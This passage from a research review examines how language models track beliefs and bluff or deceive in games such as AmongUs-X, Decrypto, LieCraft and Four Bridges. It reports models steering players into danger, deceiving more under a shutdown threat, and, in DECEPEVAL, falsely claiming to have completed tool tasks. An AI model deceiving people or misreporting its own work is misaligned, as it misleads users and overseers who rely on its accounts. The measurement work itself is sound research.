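| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |

Llama 2 70B correctly predicted its opponent's next move almost every time but still played about as well as a random player. It chose each move about equally often, which is the equilibrium strategy for the game but a poor response to an opponent who never varies. The models tested are old, so the result doesn't show that current ones would fail such a simple test.

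The same measure applies to bluffing. If Jack never bluffs in Kuhn's game, Morgan's best response wins 1/18 of a unit per hand, while her equilibrium strategy loses 1/18. If she plays the equilibrium, her regret is therefore 1/9 of a unit per hand, even though no opponent could exploit that strategy.

Low regret shows that a player adapts, but not that it attributes beliefs to other players. The player with the lowest regret in the table was a program that counts moves. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they are interested in what a model can do rather than how it does it. Functional theory of mind in their sense is therefore not enough to show that a model represents beliefs.

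*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar gap between inferring what a character in a story knows and using that knowledge to predict or judge the character's behavior. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) argues that a correct final answer may not show whether a model worked out the beliefs behind it, so it asks models for the beliefs of every relevant character. In *Observer, Not Player* (2025), a model watches a game and estimates the chance of each outcome. This design separates the model's predictions from its own play, but it can measure only literal theory of mind.

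Adapting to real people may be harder than adapting to a fixed program. *InMind* (2025) uses records of 30 human games of Avalon, a hidden-role game, with notes on how the players reasoned during play. It reports that leading models of the time had trouble adapting their strategy and matching an individual player's way of reasoning.

### Asking for beliefs during a game

In AmongUs-X, a test based on the video game Among Us, players are asked directly what they believe. In the game, crewmates carry out tasks on a spaceship while one or two hidden impostors try to kill them. When a player finds a body or calls a meeting, the survivors discuss who is guilty and vote on whether to eject someone. Mirakhor's master's thesis, *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), reports 8,718 games among 21 models from seven families.

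Before and after the discussion at each meeting, every player estimated the probability that each other player was an impostor and predicted its own vote. These answers and the game's records produce eight measures.

| Measure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | How close a player's probabilities are to the true roles |
| Deceptive efficacy | How far crewmates' suspicion of an impostor falls during a meeting |
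| Social influence | How far the other players' voting intentions shift |
| Belief volatility | How far a player's own suspicions shift |
| Intra-faction consensus | Whether one side's votes concentrate on the same target |
| Alibi grounding | Whether the rooms a player claims to have visited match those it visited |
| Zero-shot coordination | Whether players on one side spread out and support each other's claims |
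| Objective-viability tradeoff | Whether a player makes progress toward its goal and survives |

Suppose Jack is the impostor, and three crewmates put the chance that he is guilty at 20%, 25% and 30% before a meeting. If their estimates afterward are 25%, 30% and 35%, his deceptive efficacy is −0.05, because each crewmate's suspicion rose by 5 percentage points. When models played against copies of themselves, all 21 had negative average scores, between −0.005 and −0.167. Mirakhor concludes that impostors won without deceiving anyone.

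That conclusion goes too far. At a meeting, crewmates compare what they have seen, so suspicion of a guilty player should normally rise. If suspicion of Jack rose only to 30% because of his lies, when it would otherwise have reached 60%, the lies worked, but the measure would still be negative. The program also checked players' claims about where they had been and could label a claim as a lie in the listeners' instructions. This may have made impostors much easier to catch than in an ordinary game.

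Mirakhor also compared the measures with ratings based on wins. Among crewmates, the correlation between rating and detection was 0.81. Among impostors, the correlation between rating and deceptive efficacy was only 0.22, and its uncertainty range included zero. Two other rating methods gave similarly low correlations for deception, but they also gave lower correlations for detection, 0.44 and 0.48.

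The impostors' ratings were more closely related to the measure of progress and survival, at 0.47. But that measure counts the crewmates an impostor has killed, which is how impostors win, so part of the relationship comes from how the measure is defined. The uncertainty ranges for deception (−0.10 to 0.42) and survival (0.25 to 0.61) also overlap. It is safer to conclude that an impostor's rating is weak evidence of whether it lowered anyone's suspicion.

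The claim that models have solved detection is also doubtful. Consider a crewmate who knows only how many impostors there are and suspects everyone equally. In the six-player game with two impostors, two of the other five players are guilty, so he would give each of them a 40% chance. His average squared error would be

0.4 × (1 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24

AmongUs-X reports detection as one minus this error, or 0.76. The models' average in this game was 0.75, so their beliefs were no better than this crewmate's. They did better with a single impostor and five players, where the average was 0.87 and equal suspicion would score 0.81. (Both calculations assume that nobody has died yet.)

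In games between different models, the players' stated probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the players rated 70% likely to be impostors were impostors. But a player who always gave the overall share of impostors as its estimate would also be well calibrated. Mirakhor puts that player's calibration error at about 0.022, not far above the models' 0.005 to 0.018.

For 11 open models, the thesis compares these answers with the probability each model gave to the word "Yes" when asked whether a player was the impostor. In games against copies of the same model, the calibration error of these probabilities was between 0.22 and 0.42. Mirakhor attributes this to small samples, but each model contributed up to 9,000 predictions, and with that many, chance would normally add only a few hundredths to the error.

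AmongUs-X shows more than a win rate can, but it asks players about hidden roles, which a crewmate can estimate from who was near the body. It never asks them what they think others believe. An impostor choosing what to say needs a second-order belief about how much another player suspects it. Researchers could ask the impostor for that estimate and compare it with the suspicion the other player reports.

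### What the ratings in an arena can show

Large tournaments have a related problem. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes an arena, unrelated to the persuasion test of the same name, that hosted a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. Seventy-six teams entered 944 agents, which played 29,571 games and were rated with TrueSkill, the system that Vals AI used for poker.

One of the four games was Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide troops among several battlefields. In a three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, players talk and then choose privately whether to cooperate. In Codenames, teams give and interpret one-word clues. Secret Mafia, a six-player game of hidden roles, is the closest of the four to the bluffing games.

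Secret Mafia also had the least trustworthy ratings. A small group of agents made unusually many errors, such as invalid moves, which could benefit their opponents without those opponents outwitting anyone. An agent may therefore have earned a high rating only because it kept following the rules while others failed to. In Codenames, too, the ratings reflect both strategy and the ability to follow the clue rules. The ratings for Colonel Blotto and the Prisoner's Dilemma had fewer of these problems.

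Even an error-free rating measures only an agent's results, not whether it tracks other players' beliefs. A Colonel Blotto player can do well by varying troop allocations unpredictably, without estimating what the opponent expects. The best agents also repeatedly relied on structure added to the language model, and some entries had memory or could run code. If a program keeps the list of suspects for a model, the agent's rating is little evidence of whether the model could track them itself.

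The organizers have since released a fixed set of strong agents that made few errors, so newcomers can play the same opponents. This makes ratings easier to compare over time, but it doesn't change what they measure.

### Acting on what a teammate knows

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, used a game in which the best move depends on what the players believe, and varied those beliefs one at a time. The model is on a two-player team and reads a story about people entering and leaving a room while others move objects between containers. It is then told which player will have to say what one container holds. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before the player answers, the model can ask a player about a container, tell a player what is in one, or pass. Asking or telling deducts half a point, while passing carries no penalty.

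Suppose a ball goes into a box, the model's teammate leaves, and someone replaces the ball with a banana. If the teammate has to name the contents of the box, the model should pay half a point to tell him. If nobody had touched the ball, telling him would waste half a point. Four tasks tested whether the model could tell:

- whether it knew the answer itself or might have missed a change
- whether its teammate knew the answer
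- whether its teammate's belief was true or false
- whether the person in question was a teammate or an opponent

Someone who always made the same choice in a task would be right half the time. Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, some with written reasoning and some without. Ten people also took the test and did well on all four tasks.

Without written reasoning, no model did notably better than chance at recognizing its own ignorance. Models did better on other people's knowledge and beliefs, and some recent ones reached human level. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right in 90% of the scenarios about a teammate's knowledge, even without written reasoning. Ackerman's summary says that models from before mid-2025 failed every task, but this applies only to models that answered without written reasoning, and GPT-4o is one of the exceptions among those.

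Newer models were also uneven. GPT-5.2 scored 98% on both the teammate's knowledge and the teammate's true or false beliefs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98% on knowledge but only 60% on beliefs. In one scenario, Claude paid to tell a teammate that a bag held an orange, although the teammate had watched the orange go in. When Claude could reason in writing first, it noticed this and passed.

Two controls help to explain the failures. In one, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of who knew or believed what. The table gives average results for seven of the more capable models, all answering without written reasoning.

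| Task | With the story | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | 53.2% | 91.9% |
| Teammate's knowledge | 89.3% | 98.1% |
| Teammate's true or false belief | 64.3% | 97.4% |
| Teammate or opponent | 60.9% | 76.6% |

The models could therefore apply the rules well enough to choose correctly once they were given a list of the players' beliefs. The list did not help most of the weakest models, so it didn't simply reveal the answer.

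In the other control, Ackerman kept the story but asked about knowledge and beliefs directly. Six of the models named what a teammate falsely believed 99.7% of the time. This looks like the gap between literal and functional theory of mind. But the comparison isn't exact, because the question covered only false beliefs, while models were especially likely to make the mistake of telling people things they already knew.

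Other evidence also suggests that the successful models were tracking beliefs rather than reacting to the wording. Their scores fell when a scenario included extra changes in what someone knew or believed, but changed little when the extra events affected nobody's knowledge. Ackerman also searched about 4.6 trillion tokens of public training text for twelve phrases from the game and found that most were rare or absent. This makes memorized answers unlikely, though the scenarios resemble the familiar Sally story, in which an object moves while somebody is away.

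Models did much better when they reasoned in writing. The best were nearly perfect on all four tasks, and even older ones did well at modeling other people. The models often repeated the events and worked out who had seen them, producing text much like the list in the control. This suggests that they could use beliefs they had written down more easily than ones they had to track internally.

Reasoning in writing also helped the models deceive. In one scenario, an opponent knew that a bag held an apple. GPT-5-Chat chose to pass when it had to answer at once. After reasoning in writing, it gave up half a point to tell the opponent that the bag held a brick, so that the other team would miss a full point. Its written plan depended on changing what the opponent believed.

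These are among the best signs that recent models can use beliefs to choose a move. But the story states who was in the room for each event, so the model can work out what each person believes from what they saw. In Liar's Dice, Jack has to infer Morgan's beliefs from her bids, which she may have chosen to mislead him.

### Hints for one player and not another

In the word game Decrypto, a player must communicate with one person without letting another understand. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, call the players Alice, Bob and Eve. Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords that Eve can't see. On each turn, Alice receives a secret code of three different digits and gives a public hint for each digit. Bob and Eve then each guess the code. Alice and Bob lose after two wrong guesses by Bob or two right guesses by Eve,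 and win if neither happens within eight turns.

Suppose the third keyword is "thunder". The hint "Zeus" would help Bob, but if Alice has already used "lightning" for the same digit, Eve may also make the connection, so Alice has to consider what Bob and Eve each know.

The researchers recorded ten games in which pairs of people played against Llama 3.1 70B, which played Eve. The pairs won 40% of the games. The researchers then replayed the games with the same human hints and a model in Bob's place. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning won 17%, DeepSeek-R1 won 7%, and GPT-4o won 3%.

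The human result comes from only ten games and has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the gap between the humans and Claude is uncertain. The gap between the humans and the other two is more convincing. The comparison also favors the human Bobs, because Alice could adjust her hints to her human partner's mistakes, while the model that replaced him had to use hints meant for him.

When paired with each other, simple programs that chose words by their statistical similarity did better than the language models. But they won no games when they played Bob with a human as Alice. They had succeeded together because their word associations were similar, not because they worked out what a partner was thinking, so this is another case of good play without theory of mind.

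Lupu and colleagues also tested beliefs directly with a version of an experiment in which children find pencils inside a candy box. Eve first guessed the keywords. In separate prompts, the researchers then revealed the real ones and asked what she had thought they were before, or what another interceptor would have thought. They used only turns where her guess was wrong.

A model passed the easy version if it gave any answer other than the real keywords. Most models did well, and Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, slightly outperformed the reasoning models o1 and Claude 3.7. A model passed the hard version only if its answer matched Eve's original guess, and no model did so more than 10% of the time.

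The hard version is a poor test of whether a model understands false beliefs. A second interceptor could reasonably guess different words, and a model answering a separate prompt has no record of its first guess, so failure may show only that the model doesn't give the same answer twice.

The results were more worrying in a test of perspective-taking, where Alice had to predict Eve's guess after giving hints. On nearly every turn, every model except Llama predicted that Eve would guess the code correctly, but she did so only about 52% of the time. They predicted this even on the first turn, when Eve had no earlier hints and could only guess at random among 24 codes. Reminding them that Eve didn't know the keywords made no difference.

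Llama predicted Eve's exact guess less accurately than the other models did. But accuracy alone is misleading here, because a player who always predicted the correct code would be right in about 52% of cases without considering Eve's point of view.

The lay summary of the ICML 2026 version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* compares the models' weaknesses to those of children under five. The comparison seems too strong for the false-belief results, since most models did well on the easy version of that test, which is closer to what researchers ask children. It fits the perspective-taking results better.

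### Why the results differ

Ackerman found that written reasoning helped, while Lupu and colleagues found that reasoning models did worse than an older model. Release dates explain some of the difference, because Claude 3.7 and o1 came out before GPT-5 and the other recent models that did best on Ackerman's tasks. But they can't explain all of it, because written reasoning also helped older models on those tasks.

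Ackerman tested many of the same models with and without written reasoning, so the change in their scores shows what the reasoning contributed. Llama and o1 differ in much more than their use of reasoning, so Llama's better results don't show that reasoning made o1 worse. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) has a better design for testing the effect of reasoning, running two sizes of Qwen3 on story-based tests in both reasoning and non-reasoning modes. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) argues that reasoning makes models more reliable on such tests, though its analysis of several benchmarks relies on published results for slightly older models.

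The tasks also call for different skills. In Ackerman's stories, a model can write down who saw each event and work out the answer step by step. Alice has to ignore the keywords she knows and imagine how the hints look to someone who doesn't know them. Writing a long explanation of her hints may make this harder, because the explanation repeatedly mentions the keywords.

A bluffer needs both skills. If Jack makes Alice's mistake, he will expect Morgan to see through his bluff because he himself knows it is one, so he will bluff too little. A model could make this mistake and still do well on Ackerman's tasks.

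Researchers could test for belief tracking by adapting Ackerman's method to a bluffing game. Suppose a model plays Coup against Morgan and Nina, who have behaved the same way so far, and the program announces that Morgan alone has seen one of the model's two cards. Before each move, the model would estimate how likely each opponent is to believe a particular claim. If it tracks beliefs and uses them, it should give different estimates for Morgan and Nina, and it should wait until Morgan is out of the game before making claims that contradict the card she saw. A strategy learned from ordinary Coup provides no basis for either behavior.

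## Whether bluffing in a game shows a readiness to deceive outside it

How often a model bluffs need not match how well it bluffs. In Coup, Claude Sonnet 4 had the strongest tendency to bluff, but the GPT-5 and Gemini models got away with more of their bluffs. A model's bluff rate reflects both ability and willingness, but whether it would deceive people outside the game depends mainly on willingness.

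A low bluffing rate is especially hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 and o3 bid according to the odds in Liar's Poker, perhaps because they couldn't bluff well or because their training had pushed them toward honesty. Bluffing rarely can also be correct play, as in Kuhn's game when the bet is large enough.

### Telling inability from unwillingness

One test compares a model's play under a neutral prompt with its play when instructed to bluff. If it bluffs well when instructed, it also had the ability under the neutral prompt. If it tries and opponents keep catching it, it lacks the skill, and if it refuses, it is unwilling.

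In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3.6-27B play a version of Among Us inside Minecraft. Some impostors received only the rules and their role, while others also received deception tactics with worked examples. Over 192 matches, the prompt affected how often impostors won. But worked examples both encourage a model to deceive and teach it how, so this comparison can't separate willingness from ability. An instruction to deceive that included no tactics would separate them better.

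Researchers can also change what the model stands to lose. In a guessing game in *Lying to Win* (2026), a model never deceived the other player under the ordinary rules, or when the prompt defined what counted as losing. When the prompt included a threat of shutdown, the model deceived in 17% to 83% of games, depending on the kind of object in play. Its earlier rate of zero was therefore not due to an inability to deceive.

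A third approach lets the model choose whether to deceive. In most hidden-role games, a model assigned the liar's role has to deceive or play badly, so its lies show little except that it follows the rules.

### Is a permitted bluff a lie?

Even a freely chosen bluff may reveal little about honesty if the rules allow it. A liar invites others to take his word, but Liar's Dice players have agreed in advance not to trust each other's bids and can challenge a bid they doubt. On this view, a player who bids five 3s without holding any is no more dishonest than a footballer who feints.

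The usual reply is that the agreement affects what Morgan can complain about, but not what Jack is trying to do. He bids five 3s so that she will falsely believe he has some, which is deception even if she agreed to the risk.

Both sides are right about Jack's bid, because it can be deceptive without being a lie. He has to bid or challenge, and he doesn't know whether his bid is true.

Whether a bluff deceives also depends on whether it is judged by a single hand or by the whole strategy. Suppose Morgan has the 2 in Kuhn's game and knows that Jack bluffs with a third of his 1s. Before he bets, she gives him a 50% chance of having the 1. After he bets, she lowers it to 25%, which is right over many hands. His strategy hasn't misled her about how often he bluffs, but whenever he bets with the 1, he moves her estimate away from the truth.

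A false remark in Coup table talk is harder to excuse. Suppose Jack exchanges cards and keeps two Captains, but tells the other players he kept a Duke and a Contessa. He knows this is false and wants them to believe it. The rules didn't require him to speak, and nobody can challenge the remark and make him show his cards, because it isn't attached to an action.

The remark is a lie unless the players have agreed that table talk, like claims, may be false. Only some groups play that way, and even they would probably not excuse Jack for telling a beginner that the rules forbid her to challenge a Duke.

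People who bluff at cards but tell the truth at work treat the two situations differently. If a model does the same, its bluffs in a game are weak evidence of how honest it is elsewhere. One way to check is to test whether it deceives less when it has no permission to.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) tested the effect of permission to lie in a game where agents announce what they will do next turn and may attack one another. Announcements didn't match the next action in 44% of cases without permission and 65% with it. The 44% may include honest changes of plan, so it isn't a reliable measure of lying. But agents could change their plans in both conditions, so the rise suggests that permission mattered. Most of the rise came from agents announcing one target and attacking another, which increased from 17% to 34%. Permission had little effect on how often they promised peace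 and then attacked.

### Choosing to defect in LieCraft

In Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues' *LieCraft* (2026), models choose whether to take a deceptive role. Five players go on three missions, and before each mission, each player secretly chooses to be a cooperator or a defector. Cooperators earn points by playing helpful cards and identifying defectors. Defectors earn a bonus if they sabotage the mission without a majority of the cooperators accusing one of them.

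The rules stay the same, but the story changes. One version is a fantasy quest, while others involve hospitals, insurance claims or parenting. In the hospital version, defectors secretly favor certain patients. One story reverses the moral roles, with cooperators as criminals doing a job and defectors siding with undercover police.

Olson and colleagues ran more than 1,000 games with 12 models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows how often five of the models defected. The last column averages the published rates for the other eight stories.

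| Model | Fantasy quest | Criminals and police | Other eight stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24% | 26% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 43% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15% | 88% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 84% | 79% |

Claude defected least often but had the highest success rate when it did, winning nearly half the time. A low rate of deception therefore doesn't show that a model is unable to deceive. Its success rate is uncertain, though, because it probably defected only about 50 times, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points. It may also have defected only when its chances were good.

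Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models willingly took unethical roles. This conclusion is misleading for Claude, because nearly all its defections came from the fantasy quest and the story in which defectors side with the police.

They also suggest that models may behave differently when they recognize a game. They call a space in which players set aside ordinary social rules a "magic circle". Their results partly support this idea, since nine of the 12 models defected more often in the fantasy quest than on average. But both Gemma models and Llama 3.3 defected less often there, so a model's behavior in an obvious game can overstate or understate its willingness to deceive elsewhere. Even the realistic stories are games with points and roles, so none of these rates measures behavior in real work.

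Olson and colleagues also tested versions of the open models with weights altered to make them less likely to refuse requests. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often, while Qwen and Llama changed less. The altered models were worse at achieving their goals.

### Messages that don't match the move

In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2026) used simpler games to test whether models deceive when doing so is advantageous. A model chose A or B, then wrote a message to another player, who chose next. The instructions did not mention deception. If the model chose A and wrote that it had chosen B, the researchers counted a mismatch.

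The main game was Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. A model that always told the truth about its choice, or always lied, would give the choice away. At equilibrium, the message is therefore false half the time and gives the other player no information. The highest rate of mismatch between message and choice in the study was about 50%, but a model that wrote its messages at random would also reach that rate.

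Taylor and Bergen changed one feature of the game at a time to rule out random mistakes. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Qwen3, with 144 trials per condition.

| Change to the game | Models with significantly fewer mismatches |
|---|---|
| All payoffs are zero | 11 of 18 |
| The other player chooses before the message | 11 of 18 |
| The payoffs reward cooperation | 4 of 18 |
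| The prompt adds that lying is morally wrong | 8 of 18 |

The first two changes remove any benefit from a false message. Many models responded to them, so their mismatches weren't just errors. The cooperative game had less effect, perhaps because a false message can still be useful there. A model could encourage the other player to take the risky option that pays both of them well, while taking the safe option itself. Models said they would take the risky option and then chose the safe one in 244 trials, and did the reverse in 66.

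The moral reminder tests willingness more directly because it does not change the payoffs. GPT-4 Turbo stopped misrepresenting its choices, while Llama 3 70B kept doing so fairly often. GPT-4 Turbo may have treated the message as a statement that ought to be true, or it may have taken the reminder as an instruction.

Reasoning models misrepresented their choices more often than closely related models without reasoning training, and responded more strongly to the payoffs. A weaker model may tell the truth because it hasn't noticed that a false message would help, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning models are less honest. Taylor and Bergen don't claim that the models intend to deceive, and they say that researchers still need to test whether the behavior extends to realistic settings.

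### One player who knows the danger

In Casey, Simeone and colleagues' *Four Bridges* (2026), nobody has a deceptive role. Four players each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food and the fourth is a "death room". A player alone with food gains two points, two who share gain one each, and three or more gain nothing. A player who enters the death room loses a point. One player receives a private message naming that room, and the other three don't know that anyone has a secret.

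Deception gives the informed player a small advantage. If everyone avoids the death room and spreads out, two players each have a room to themselves and the other two must share one, for an average of 1.5 points. If one of the others enters the death room and the rest spread out, the informed player gets 2.

Eight models from 2026 each played the informed role 49 times. Casey and colleagues classified 73% of all runs as deceptive, with large differences between models:

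- Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6: 100%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 90%
- GLM-5.2: 78%
- Claude Sonnet 5: 59%
- GPT-5.6 Luna: 49%
- GPT-5.6 Terra: 6%

More capable models in the Claude and GPT families weren't more honest. But the 73% figure depends on a broad definition of deception that includes staying silent. Grok stayed silent or endorsed someone else's dangerous plan in 69% of its runs. Opus went further and proposed the death room to another player in 90% of its runs. In one run, it claimed West for itself and suggested a "simple plan" with one player per room, which put another player in the death room.

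Only one of the 392 runs fell into the category for false statements about a room's safety or the player's own knowledge. Much as in Skull, the models misled others mostly without saying anything false.

Silence may also have been an attempt to follow the rules. The prompt describes the message as private, and in one run Sonnet wrote that revealing what it knew might be against the rules. That could excuse keeping quiet, but it would not excuse steering another player into the death room.

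In a second version, everyone knew that one player was informed, but not which one. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, including from 90% to 0% for Sol and from 100% to 18% for Opus. If models deceived because everyone had accepted the risk, deception should have risen, since the players now knew that somebody had a secret. The informed players may have told the truth because the others pressed them for it. Fable and Grok still deceived often, and outright lies became more common. In 39 runs, most of them Grok's, the informed player denied knowing anything.

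Raising the stakes had less effect. When the private message said that the death room would permanently eliminate anyone who entered, only Opus changed much, and it still deceived in 76% of runs. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that a model may give less weight to the consequences if it treats the situation as a game.

### Do the same models deceive in ordinary tasks?

No published study appears to have compared how often models bluff in a game with how often they are dishonest in ordinary tasks. Ahn and colleagues found that models that did well as impostors also tended to do well as crewmates, but this compares skill in two roles of the same game rather than willingness to deceive.

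Xu, Yu and colleagues' *DECEPEVAL* (2026), a test of honesty in professional tasks, includes four of the Four Bridges models, which allows a rough comparison. In one example, a tool reports that a file doesn't exist, and the test is whether the model claims to have downloaded it. Each task has a neutral version and one that adds an inducement, such as a reward or a threat of replacement. The table shows the share of deceptive runs in the neutral version, then in the version with an inducement.

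| Model | Four Bridges | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 9% / 36% | 20% / 64% | 58% / 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 2% / 37% | 2% / 32% | 2% / 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 11% / 36% | 22% / 68% | 53% / 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6% | 5% / 46% | 11% / 27% | 6% / 85% |

Sol deceived 15 times as often as Terra in the game, but less often in all three kinds of neutral task. Opus and Sonnet differed by 41 percentage points in the game but by at most six on every professional measure. These results are no evidence that the game predicts dishonesty at work, though four models are far too few to rule it out. The tests also measure different behavior, since Four Bridges counts withholding information from rivals, while Xu and colleagues count misleading reports about the model's own work.

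Dishonesty varies even between ordinary tasks. When given an inducement, DeepSeek V4-Pro deceived in 81% of tool-use tasks but only 22% of coding tasks, so a single bluff rate in a game is unlikely to predict both.

Better evidence of a connection comes from changing a model and seeing whether its behavior changes in both settings. Casey and colleagues did this with two existing methods for making models answer questions more honestly, both of which members of their team had helped develop. One adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, and the other trains it further. In Four Bridges, Qwen3.6-27B deceived in 86% of runs with neither method, 0% with the strongest adjustment and 6% with the extra training.

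*The Point of No Return* reports a similar connection inside four small reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B. The models played the card game Bluff and acted as car sellers, investment advisers, job candidates and maze guides, without instructions to deceive. The researchers identified small sets of attention heads, the components that control which earlier text a model draws on. Changing the heads selected in one setting also reduced deception in the others.

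Some of that deception may have been error, since any maze advice that wasn't on a shortest path counted as deceptive. But both studies suggest that deception in games and elsewhere depends on some of the same processes within a model. That doesn't mean that models which bluff more also lie more in work tasks, because a single change can reduce both behaviors within a model even if the two aren't correlated across models.
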